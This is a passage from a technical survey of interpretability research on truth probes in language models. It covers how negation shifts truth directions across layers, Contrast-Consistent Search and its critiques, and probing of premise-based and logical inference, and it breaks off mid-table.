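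Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B. They plotted the activations of affirmative and negated city sentences at several layers and compared the direction that separates true from false in each group. The two directions were opposite in early layers, roughly perpendicular at layer 12, and aligned in later layers. These stages correspond to the bottom, middle and top rows of the table. The direction for affirmative sentences follows t_G + t_P and the direction for negated ones follows t_G − t_P, so the two are opposite when t_P dominates and aligned when t_G does.

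They similarly suggest that early layers represent something like "close association", since Paris and France go together whether or not the sentence contains "not", and that later layers represent a more abstract concept that tracks truth for both polarities. A network that has only linked Paris with France has not yet evaluated whether the core statement is true, but simple sentences about cities can't distinguish association from truth. Sentences in which the wrong answer is more familiar would be a better test. For example, Sydney is more closely associated with Australia than Canberra is, but "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false.

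Probes can show that the signal along t_P shrinks across layers as the signal along t_G grows, but not how the network gets from one to the other. The network might use the signal along t_P, together with the "not", to compute the signal along t_G, or it might compute the truth of the sentence separately while the earlier signal fades.

### Probe, layer or model?

Researchers have offered three explanations for Levinstein and Herrmann's result. Levinstein and Herrmann attributed it to what the probe had learned, while Poulis and colleagues attribute it to the layer it was probing. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the inconsistency lies in the language model, and that only more capable models represent truth in the same way for affirmative and negated statements.

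To test this, Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about each of the six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They used eight Llama models and four kinds of probe, including logistic regression, a mass-mean probe and a small neural network.

| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
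| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The kind of probe made little difference for Llama-2-13B-Chat and more capable models, which counts against the idea that simple probes are too crude to find a truth direction. Probes on Mistral-7B, which Bao and colleagues rank in ability between the models in the two middle rows, also transferred on four topics.

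However, Bao and colleagues set a low threshold for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a transfer, so a probe that ranked 51% of pairs correctly would have passed. Their count of failures doesn't distinguish chance performance from reversed scores. If t_G and t_P are nearly equal in length, a small change in either length can also move a topic from failure to success.

A bigger problem is that Bao and colleagues read only one layer per model. They chose it with Bürger and colleagues' measure, which finds the layer where truth is easiest to detect, but a model may reach that layer before it has processed the negation. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they chose layer 13, next to the layer where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P evenly matched. They also chose layer 13 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, and Marks and Tegmark had found the two truth lines roughly perpendicular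 at layer 12 in one of those models. One would expect transfer on some topics but not others at that stage. In the 70-billion-parameter models they read layer 33, which gives the network many more layers to process the "not".

Poulis and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence that the layer matters than Bao and colleagues' are that the model matters. Poulis and colleagues kept the model, sentences and training method the same, and the probe trained on affirmative statements went from reversed scores at earlier layers to good ones at later layers. They also tested three other models, the smallest being Gemma-2-2b-it, with two billion parameters. In all four models, probes trained on one simple factual task, such as plain city sentences, generally worked well on the others, including negation. So a model doesn't need to be large for this kind of transfer, though Gemma-2 is newer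 than Llama-2 and may be more capable than its size suggests.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, July 2026), an independent researcher's study of small models, shows how misleading results from a single layer can be. Vicidomini wrote each fact in four forms (affirmative and negated, true and false) and used different facts for training and testing. In layer 14 of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B, the direction derived from affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones.

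Memorisation cannot explain the reversed scores of Vicidomini's probe, because the probe was trained and tested on different facts. Bao and colleagues tested their probes on negated versions of the training facts. A probe that had memorised "Paris" and "France" as a true pair would tend to call "Paris is not in France" true as well, which would lower its score on negated sentences.

The truth direction for affirmative sentences and the one for negated sentences had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the formula relates this number to their lengths:

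cosine = (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

A value of −0.415 means |t_P|² is about 2.4 times |t_G|², so the formula correctly predicts the reversed scores. Vicidomini also found t_P without using labels for which sentences were negated. He took the difference between the activations of the true and the false sentence in each pair, pooled pairs of both polarities, and found the main direction along which these differences vary. At layer 15, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G.

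Yet the general direction t_G, which requires training on both polarities, had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated sentences at layer 14. So the layer already contained information about whether a negated sentence was true, even though the truth of the core statement was the stronger signal. This complicates Poulis and colleagues' suggestion that a reversed score in early layers means the model has not yet computed the truth of the sentence. A reversed score shows only that t_P is stronger than t_G. The figures come from one small model and one author, but they agree with the formula's prediction.

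These results also support part of Levinstein and Herrmann's original diagnosis, that the probe had learned a feature that matches truth only under the conditions of its training. At the same layer of the same model, whether a direction works on negated sentences depends on the choice of training sentences. The probe's failure therefore didn't mean that the model lacked a feature that matches truth more reliably.

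Adding negated sentences to a probe's training data doesn't remove every dependence on that data. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for both plain and negated city sentences became almost perpendicular to those found without the question. At some layers, probes trained on the bare sentences did much worse on the new prompts. Replacing the question with an irrelevant phrase also changed the directions, but less. A detector trained on isolated statements may therefore need retraining to work on questions and answers.

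A probe may also fail because the model hasn't learned the relevant facts, which explains some wrong answers to negated questions as well. Bürger and colleagues' direction did poorly on sentences such as "Gideon Sundback did not live in the U.S.", but also on their affirmative versions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini's method reached an AUROC of 0.938 on well-known affirmative facts and 0.792 on a more obscure collection, only about a third of which the model could complete correctly. A fair comparison of models should therefore use facts that all of them have learned.

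Within a single model, changing either the training sentences or the layer can turn a reversed score into a good one. The choice of model probably matters too. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_G had overtaken t_P by layer 16 of 32, whereas in Qwen2.5-1.5B t_P was still well ahead at layers 14 and 15 of 28. Marks and Tegmark also found a difference between models in statements without the word "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction to those of the form "x is smaller than y", while in LLaMA-2-70B both kinds separated in the same direction.

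But these comparisons don't show whether weaker models never form a strong general truth direction or form one only in later layers. Llama-2-7B is the most important case because its probes failed on all six topics. Running the same test at every layer of that model, and reporting the AUROC values instead of a count of successes, would help a lot to answer this question.

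## Training a probe on the rule that a statement and its denial cannot both be true

The truth probes in the previous section were trained on sentences that researchers had labelled true or false. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they already know, and a probe trained on a mistaken label learns the mistake. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It aims to find what a model internally represents as true even when its output is false, for instance because training has led it to repeat common misconceptions. CCS relies on the rule that the answer to a clear-cut question can't be both "Yes" and "No".

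### How the method works

For each question, the experimenter writes two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−). The second denies that cats are mammals without using the word "not". The experimenter runs both texts through the model and saves the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ in whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No" and in whether it is true or false. A probe that detected only the final word would satisfy the rule perfectly, by labelling every "Yes" text true and every "No" text false. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts.

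Suppose along some direction "Yes" adds 5 and "No" subtracts 5, while a true text adds 1 and a false one subtracts 1. "Are cats mammals?" then gives 6 for "Yes" and −6 for "No", and "Are cats reptiles?" gives 4 and −4. The average is 5 for the "Yes" texts and −5 for the "No" texts. Subtracting each group's average from its values gives 1 and −1 for the mammal question and −1 and 1 for the reptile question, so only the effect of truth remains.

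The probe turns each activation into a probability in the same way as logistic regression, but training minimises the sum of two different penalties, averaged over all pairs:

consistency = (p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))²

confidence = min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, but a probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything. The confidence term rules this out, because it is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. Here are some possible outputs for "Are cats mammals?":

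| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer a question, the trained probe averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which gives 0.85 in the top row and 0.15 in the bottom one. Both rows get the same penalty, even though the bottom one gives the wrong answer. Training therefore sorts the questions into two groups without showing which group has the answer "Yes". Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe's reported accuracy can't fall below 50%. They also describe a way to choose the assignment without labels, by joining two statements from opposite groups with "and". One of the two should be false, so the combined statement should be false too, and the group the probe puts it in is the false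 one.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, topic classification and common-sense reasoning. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Uses labels? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | no | 62.8% |
| The same, adjusted so that each answer is equally common | no | 67.2% |
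| First principal component of the differences between x+ and x− | no | 70.1% |
| CCS | no | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression | yes | 83.7% |

CCS did somewhat better than the models' own answers, but the gap to logistic regression shows that the activations held much more information than CCS extracted. All these models are now old, and only GPT-J predicts the next token from the preceding text, as current chatbots do. CCS reached 61.7% accuracy on GPT-J.

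Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the extra text may just have confused the model. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that the model encoded the right answers but gave wrong ones.

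*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports weaker results for CCS: 67% on GSM8K (maths problems), 63% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 53% on Alpaca (instructions and responses). These figures come from the best layer for each dataset, yet the paper's own label-free method scored higher, at 77%, 91% and 68%. CCS remains a standard point of comparison, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) includes it among the methods it studies.

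### Other features that obey the rule

The principal component in the table does not use the rule about "Yes" and "No", yet it scored within about a point of CCS. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the rule has little to do with truth.

They first prove that a probe can minimize the training penalties by tracking any yes/no property of a question. For example, let h be 1 for questions about an animal and 0 for the rest. If a probe has p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h, the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both penalties are zero, the lowest possible value. The probe's final answer is h, so it answers "Yes" to "Are cats reptiles?" because the question is about an animal.

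A second theorem shows that we can flip any probe's answers to any set of questions without changing the total penalty, by replacing both probabilities for each of those questions with 1 minus their value. A low penalty is therefore no evidence that any particular answer is right. To prove the theorem, Farquhar and colleagues use a version of the confidence term that also counts probabilities close to 1 as confident.

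Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems don't show that a linear probe can compute such a function or that training would find it. A direction that only indicated whether a question is about an animal would give x+ and x− the same score, which breaks the rule. The probe would need a direction that combines the property with the answer, for example one that is positive for animal questions ending in "Yes" and for non-animal questions ending in "No".

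Their experiments show that probes do find such combinations. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews that were each followed by a statement that the sentiment was "positive" or "negative". CCS classified these reviews accurately. Then they added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes instead predicted the added word perfectly. Two methods that don't use the rule, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, also switched to predicting the added word.

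Farquhar and colleagues next replaced the random words with an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her view of the review, which was positive or negative at random. The probes predicted Alice's view rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether two words match, because "positive" or "negative" appears in the prompt both as Alice's view and as the proposed answer. This is a simpler explanation than the model representing what Alice believes.

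That explanation doesn't apply to a third experiment, because Alice doesn't state a view on the text being classified. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and in the worked examples Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. The probes differed only in their random starting values. They did well on other topics, so they hadn't failed to learn the task. The other two label-free methods mostly gave the correct topic, even for texts about companies.

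The effect varied between models. T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training to follow instructions, was more resistant to the random words, and its probes followed Alice's opinion only after she repeated it several times. Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout, so the information about the correct answer was still present, but the added text had made another feature more prominent. Someone using CCS without labels could not tell which feature the probe had found, because the penalty is low in either case.

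### Pairs with and without "not"

CCS can also pair a sentence with its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". According to Bürger and colleagues' formula, this pairing should favour the general truth direction, t_G. The two sentences share a core statement, so once we subtract each group's average, their positions are the same along t_P and opposite along t_G. A probe along t_P would break the rule by giving both sentences the same probability, while a probe along t_G would satisfy it.

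Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on this rule in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), using LLaMA-30B and statements about science and companies. The probes had low penalties but were only 50 to 57% accurate. In the last layer, the average probability was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, although about half of each group were true. The probe had learned to detect "not", even though subtracting each group's average activation is meant to prevent this.

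The type of probe may be part of the reason. These figures come from a small neural network with one hidden layer, which can also use differences in how the two groups are scattered. A linear probe could hardly produce such a large gap, because after the subtraction its average score is the same for both groups. But Levinstein and Herrmann say that other set-ups gave similar results, so a linear probe might not have solved the problem. They read only the last layer and the fourth and eighth from the end, and results might be better in the middle layers, where other researchers found strong truth directions.

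They also doubt that stricter rules of probability would help. The probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" add up to 1. A probe for commonly believed truths would therefore obey the rule just as well as a probe for truth.

### Attempts at repair

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, used Llama-2-7B to test what the consistency and confidence terms each contribute to CCS. On the city sentences, CCS was 99% accurate with both terms, 98% without the consistency term, and 70% without the confidence term. Preventing the constant 0.5 answer by other means didn't restore the accuracy, so the confidence term must do more than prevent that answer. Schouten and Bloem found that it also pushes the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, which helps when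 truth is one of the largest differences between the texts.

Schouten and Bloem propose a more direct test for each direction. Adding the activations for a statement and its denial cancels whatever is opposite in them, so the sums vary little along a direction that fits the rule. The sums could also vary little because nothing varies much along that direction, so they compare the variation of the sums with the variation of the individual activations. This comparison has an exact solution that doesn't depend on random starting values, and it ranks all the directions instead of returning just one.

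The ranking can show when a dataset contains more than one feature that obeys the rule. On COPA, a test of choosing the more likely cause or effect, both CCS and the new method performed at about chance. The top-ranked direction separated pleasant answers, such as smiling at a queue-jumper, from unpleasant ones, such as confronting him. The second direction gave the correct answer 70% of the time. This partly addresses Farquhar and colleagues' objection, since a user can see that there are two candidates. But the user would still have to read the examples to recognize that the first direction tracks sentiment, and would need labels to establish that the second predicts the correct answer better.

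Schouten and Bloem also applied the method to city sentences in groups of four, which gave the right or wrong country, with or without "not". It found three perpendicular directions, which separated the sentences by truth, by the truth of the core statement (the sentence without any "not") and by polarity. The first two match t_G and t_P, so this contrast-based method largely agrees with the supervised probes.

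Laurito and colleagues published another repair in 2024, which groups the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately. If the "Banana" prompts formed one cluster and the "Shed" prompts another, this would remove the average difference between them. Schouten and Bloem report that the method made CCS more accurate in various settings, but it depends on the distracting feature forming clusters and on truth not forming them.

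### Does answering "No" resemble "not"?

CCS treats "Is Paris in Australia? No" and "Paris is not in Australia" as two ways of expressing the same thing. None of the experiments above directly tests whether a model represents them in the same way. Burns and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset often worked on others, even when the answers changed from "Yes" and "No" to "positive" and "negative". But they didn't train a probe on answers to questions and test it on sentences with "not". Such a probe might not transfer, given how much a question format changed Poulis and colleagues' truth directions.

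Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, come closer. They wrote pairs of harmful and safe statements, many of which differ only in "not", and added "Yes" or "No" to each. A single CCS probe then scored all four texts. With the Paris example in place of theirs, the texts would be:

| Text | What it expresses |
|---|---|
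| Paris is in Australia. Yes | affirms P |
| Paris is in Australia. No | denies P |
| Paris is not in Australia. Yes | affirms "not P" |
| Paris is not in Australia. No | denies "not P" |

If the probe treats denial like negation, the two middle texts should get similar scores, and so should the first and the last. Sadiekh and colleagues combine both comparisons in one measure, called polar consistency. A second measure, the contradiction index, is high when the probe gives high scores to both a statement and its opposite, or low scores to both. The index is 0 for a perfectly consistent probe and 0.5 for one that scores every text 0.5.

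In the larger models (two to nine billion parameters), the median contradiction index was 0.41 at layers where the probe separated harmful from safe statements at least 75% of the time. That is much closer to 0.5 than to 0, so the agreement was weak. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed both measures considerably, which indicates that the scores depended on the negation, not just the number of words.

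Even a perfect result would not settle the question. The probe reduces each activation to one number, and two activations can have the same score while differing in every other direction. Also, the labels in this experiment are "harmful" and "safe", so the probe may not be tracking truth at all. In English, "No" after a negated sentence can mean either "that's false" or "no, it isn't", so it is unclear what score the last text in the table should get.

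To test this directly, researchers could train a probe on "Yes" and "No" answers to affirmative questions and apply it, without retraining, to plain sentences with and without "not", then do the same in reverse. If the probes transferred both ways, researchers could use patching to copy the activation at the end of "Is Paris in Australia? No" over the one at the end of "Paris is not in Australia", and check whether the model still answers later questions about Paris in the same way. In all these experiments, however, the researcher supplies the "No" and the model only reads it. Researchers would need a further test to find out whether the model uses the same representation when it produces a "No" itself.

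## Detecting simple logical inference

In the experiments so far, each statement was true or false on its own. In an inference, the truth of one statement depends on others, as in this example:

The museum or the library is open. The museum is not open. So the library is open.

Logicians write the pattern as "P or Q; not P; so Q". A model's training data doesn't include whether an unnamed library is open, so the model can reach the conclusion only by combining the premises. A probe could track the inference only if the activations contained different information after each sentence.

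| Sentence | What a probe would have to read at its end |
|---|---|
| The museum or the library is open. | At least one of the two is open, but not which. |
| The museum is not open. | The museum is closed, which leaves the library. |
| So the library is open. | This is true, given the other two sentences. |

### Statements joined by "and" or "or"

Bao and colleagues trained truth probes for Llama-3.1-8B on single statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs of affirmative statements joined by "and" or "or". The training set already covered the facts in these pairs, so only the combination was new. All four kinds of probe did better than chance, but their scores for "or" were noticeably lower on animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary. Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" is harder for the model to interpret. The ambiguity of the English word may contribute,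 since "P or Q" sometimes means "one or the other, but not both", which is false when both parts are true.

Success on these statements is weaker evidence of logical processing than success on negated ones. Suppose the activation at the end of the sentence contained only a total, with 1 point added for each true part and 1 subtracted for each false part.

| Parts | Total | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
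|---|---|---|---|
| both true | 2 | true | true |
| one true, one false | 0 | false | true |
| both false | −2 | false | false |

Every true "and" statement has a higher total than every false one, and the same goes for "or". A probe that read this total would therefore have an AUROC of 1 on either kind, even if the network had ignored the connective. With negation, a simple sum gave only 0.5. Only the middle row can show whether the network has applied the connective. "Paris is in France or Madrid is in Italy" is true, and replacing "or" with "and" makes it false without changing the total. Bao and colleagues scored the two kinds separately, so their results don't show whether a probe could tell these two sentences apart.

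### Tasks that need an intermediate result

Poulis and colleagues made their tasks gradually harder to find out when truth directions stop working. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Example of a true statement | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | early to middle layers |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | early to middle layers |
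| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | late layers |
| Arithmetic, one to three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | late layers |

There was also a counting task with two countries and six cities, which behaved like the one with five cities.

A probe trained on the two-city lists classified those lists almost perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but mostly along a different direction from the one that worked for the shorter ones. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

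Poulis and colleagues varied the length of the list to find the source of the difficulty. Performance dropped when the list grew from two cities to three, and changed little between three and five. They conclude that the obstacle is counting, because with two cities the model can just check whether both are in the country. In terms of the running total, every extra match makes "exactly 2" more likely to be true when there are two cities, but a third match makes it false when there are three. A linear probe therefore can't rank the three-city statements by adding up separate facts. The network has to count the matches and compare the result with the number in the sentence.

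Some of the decline may have other causes. The harder statements are longer, and Poulis and colleagues trained the probes on only 700 equations per task, fewer than for the city sentences. But a shortage of data can't explain the poor results on counting, because those probes had the most training examples, 1,400. Poulis and colleagues also didn't check the models' answers, so a low score on three-step arithmetic may mean that the model had not worked out the answer.

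Asking the model to judge correctness improved transfer between some tasks. At layer 25, a probe trained on bare one-step equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on city sentences, including negated ones and pairs joined by "and". When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct and ended with "Answer:", the average rose to 1. Probes trained on two-step equations improved from weak transfer to an AUROC of 0.96. So equations and city sentences seem to share a signal for correctness, which is clearer when the model is about to answer.

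Both the question and the final "Answer:" in the prompt mattered. A meaningless phrase before the statement, with "Answer:" at the end, did not improve transfer in this way. When the prompt included the question but not "Answer:", the truth directions stayed close to those for bare sentences. No prompt made the probes transfer well to the longer counting tasks.

### Premises in the prompt

Unlike the truth of a city sentence or an equation, the museum inference depends on other information in the prompt. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put one or more statements, the premises, before another, the hypothesis, and measured how truth probes' scores for the hypothesis changed.

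One of their datasets consists of descriptions of pictures that the model can't see. The premise might be "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet". The other dataset uses school science questions, with relevant facts as premises and a possible answer as the hypothesis. The prompt adds after each premise that it "is correct" or "is incorrect". Schouten and colleagues call the premises marked incorrect "negated", but the wording of those premises doesn't change, so this is a test of denial.

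They define several errors relative to the effect of the real premise. Suppose the probe gives "The children are wet" a probability of 0.5 on its own and 0.8 after the premise about the water, so that the premise effect is 0.3. Other texts in front of the hypothesis might then give these results:

| Text before the hypothesis | Probability | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the premise with its letters replaced at random | 0.65 | E1: meaningless text changes the result | 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 |
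| an unrelated premise about a guitarist | 0.74 | E2: irrelevant text changes the result | 0.24/0.3 = 0.8 |
| the real premise, marked "incorrect" | 0.59 | E3: a denied premise still gives support | 0.09/0.3 = 0.3 |
| the real premise, marked "incorrect" | 0.59 | E4: denied and affirmed premises have different effects | 0.21/0.3 = 0.7 |

A separate score, SV, measures changes in the wrong direction. If the premise about the water lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.4, SV would be 0.1.

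E3 and E4 can't both be zero, because they reflect opposite assumptions about how the model treats the prompt. E3 should be zero if the model accepts whatever the prompt states, since a denied premise would then give no support. E4 should be zero if the model relies on its own estimate of whether the premise is true, since the words "correct" and "incorrect" would then make no difference. The museum inference requires the first behaviour, because the model has to accept that the museum is closed.

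The averages below come from Schouten and colleagues' most accurate logistic regression probes for Llama-2-7B, which they trained on prompts with affirmed premises.

| Hypothesis | No premise | Premise affirmed | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, supported by the premise | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Science, contradicted by the premise | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Picture, supported by the premise | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
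| Picture, contradicted by the premise | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Affirmed premises had a large effect in the right direction. Denying a science premise removed most of that effect, but denying a picture description removed little of it. This is surprising because the model may already know the scientific facts and could disregard a prompt that calls them incorrect, whereas it has no other information about the picture. However, an incorrect description may still indicate roughly what the picture shows. For example, if a description says four children are in the water but there are only three, the children are still wet. The small effect of denying a description therefore does not necessarily mean that the model failed to process the word "incorrect".

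Training also affects how sensitive a model is to whether the prompt affirms or denies a premise. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version was much more sensitive to this than the base version.

### How far irrelevant text moves the probe

E1 and E2 measure how far irrelevant text moves the probe on average, not how often it does so. For probes trained without premises on Llama-2-7B, both scores were often close to 1, so random letters or an unrelated statement moved the probe about as far as the real premise. Probes trained with premises did better. The science probe in the table scored 0.52 on E1 and 0.58 on E2. The larger Llama-2-13B wasn't consistently better. Among its logistic regression probes trained without premises, the most accurate one moved 1.8 times as far for random letters as for real science premises.

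Ratios like these can become very large when the real premise hardly changes the probe's output. Schouten and colleagues report trimmed averages, which leave out extreme values, but some exaggeration may remain. Irrelevant text also affected the model's own answers. On the science questions, Llama-2-7B's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" gave an E1 of 0.96 and an E2 of 0.90.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that, in most cases, relevant context changed the representation of truth more than random context did. It compared the two only in the final layer.

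When a truth probe scores a conclusion higher after a premise, that alone is poor evidence that the model has connected the two. The score should also be higher than it is after an irrelevant statement of similar length.

### Changing a premise inside the model

Schouten and colleagues then used the truth direction to intervene on Llama-2-13B. They took science prompts with affirmed premises and shifted the activations of those premises from true towards false by the average distance between true and false statements. They applied the shift in layers 8 to 14, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, then measured where the hypothesis lay along the same direction.

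The intervention made hypotheses less probable when the premises supported them and more probable when the premises contradicted them. If it had pushed all later statements towards "false", both kinds of hypothesis would have become less probable. The effect therefore depended on the relation between premise and hypothesis, which is good evidence that the network uses something along this direction when it evaluates the hypothesis.

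The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points. In the same model, real premises had raised the probability of supported hypotheses by roughly 20 to 40 points, depending on the probe, so the truth direction probably carries only part of the premises' influence. Directions found by logistic regression had weaker effects than those found by the mass-mean method, as in Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments. The experiment measured the probe's score for the hypothesis, so it doesn't show whether the model would have given a different answer.

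### Attention heads that find a rule

The intervention shows that a premise can affect a conclusion through the truth direction, but it doesn't show how the network selects the relevant premise from several. *A Implies B* (2024) looked for the parts of Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B that make this selection. A typical problem gives two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and states that A and D are true and B is false. The model has to determine whether C is true. Given several worked examples, it writes a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, in this case "A is true".

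The study focuses on the first letter of the proof because the model must find the right rule and fact before it can produce that letter. Researchers patched in activations from a prompt that asked about E instead of C, and checked which components moved the model towards that prompt's answer. In Gemma-2-9B, they identified four groups of attention heads this way.

| Group | What the heads do |
|---|---|
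| Rule-locating heads | find the rule that ends in the letter in question |
| Rule-moving heads | carry information about that rule to the end of the prompt |
| Fact-processing heads | attend to the relevant fact |
| Decision heads | attend to the letter that begins the proof |

Researchers call a set of components like this a circuit. To test whether this circuit was sufficient, they let 13 heads from these groups process the normal prompt and froze all the others at their activations from the altered prompt. The model's preference for the correct letter was still 94% as strong as usual. It fell to 17% when they also froze the fact-processing heads, and freezing any of the other three groups made the model prefer the wrong letter.

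Another experiment tested the role of the rule-locating heads by swapping the order of the two rules, which changes where a head must attend but not the correct answer. As expected, patching in the activations that these heads use to locate a rule had the strongest effect.

The two smaller models did worse on rules with "and", so the researchers studied them only on rules with "or", where Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof about 83% of the time. Gemma-2-27B, which had to handle both, had similar groups of heads, along with some that attended to the words "and" and "or" and strongly affected the answer. This is more direct evidence than Bao and colleagues' probe scores that a network processes a connective, because the researchers swapped "and" and "or" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

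### Applying "not" to new combinations

A network might learn "not" as a general operation, or learn a separate response for each kind of expression that "not" can precede. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested this by training small networks to find truth values that make a formula true. For "not a, and either b or c", one correct answer is "a false, b true". Despite the word "Probing" in the title, they examined the networks' answers, not their activations. The largest networks had about 1.8 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the language models above.

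The researchers removed one combination at a time from the training data. To exclude "not" before an "or" formula, for example, they rewrote "not (a or b)" as the equivalent "not a and not b". The networks still saw formulas with the same meaning, but never with that structure.

Transformers, the type of network used in current language models, could apply "not" to a variable that had never been negated in training. But standard transformers failed when "not" came before an "and", "or" or "exclusive or" formula if that combination was missing from training. They often gave an answer that would have been right without the "not". For example, one set both variables to true for "not (e and b)". Other architectures did better on some combinations, but none could solve even "not (a or b)" after training without "not" before "or".

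When the training data included every combination, all the networks got at least 97.5% of such short formulas right, so the failures came from the combinations missing in training. Language models learn from far more varied data and may not have such gaps. In the museum inference, "not" applies to a simple statement, as in the case the small transformers handled well. "Neither the museum nor the library is open" would be closer to the case they failed on.

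### Ruling out an alternative

None of the experiments above isolates the distinctive step in the museum inference, which is using the falsity of one statement to establish another. In Schouten and colleagues' prompts, denying a premise weakened its effect on the hypothesis but didn't prove anything new. In *A Implies B*, the truth of A is enough to prove C, and the falsity of B matters only because the proof mustn't cite B.

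Syllogisms also require a model to choose between terms in the premises. For "All A are B. All B are C. So all A are", the correct completion is C, although B, the middle term, appears in both premises. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Syllogistic Reasoning in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2024), Kim, Valentino and Freitas describe a circuit that suppresses the middle term.

A similar mechanism could produce the right conclusion about the museum without processing "not". The museum appears in both premises, so suppressing the repeated term leaves only the library. But the same mechanism would also produce "library" after "The museum or the library is open. The museum is indeed open", where the conclusion doesn't follow. An experiment would need to include cases like that one:

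| Premises | "The library is open" |
|---|---|
| The museum or the library is open. The museum is not open. | follows |
| The museum or the library is open. The museum is indeed open. | does not follow |
| The museum is not open. | does not follow |
| The museum or the library is open. The library is not open. | is false |

A probe that detected the inference would score the conclusion highest in the first row. The second row tests for a mechanism that only suppresses repeated words, and the third tests for one that does not use the "or" premise. The last row tests whether the probe gives a high score to any statement about the library once the prompt has mentioned it.

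The result could also depend on which token researchers probe. *A Implies B* describes the language models as "lazy" because they do most of the relevant processing only after the question. By contrast, in three-layer networks trained on the same kind of problem, a linear probe could read part of the answer as early as the second layer. If a language model also delays the museum inference until it needs the answer, a probe at the end of "The museum is not open" would find nothing about the library, even if the model goes on to answer correctly. Comparing that position with the end of "So the library is open" would help to distinguish a conclusion the model reaches late from one it never reaches.

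## What a probe's success does not show

When a probe classifies new sentences correctly, researchers may conclude that the information is in the activation, that the model computed it to process negation, or that the model's answer depends on it. Each of these claims needs its own test.

| Claim about "Paris is not in Australia" | Test |
|---|---|
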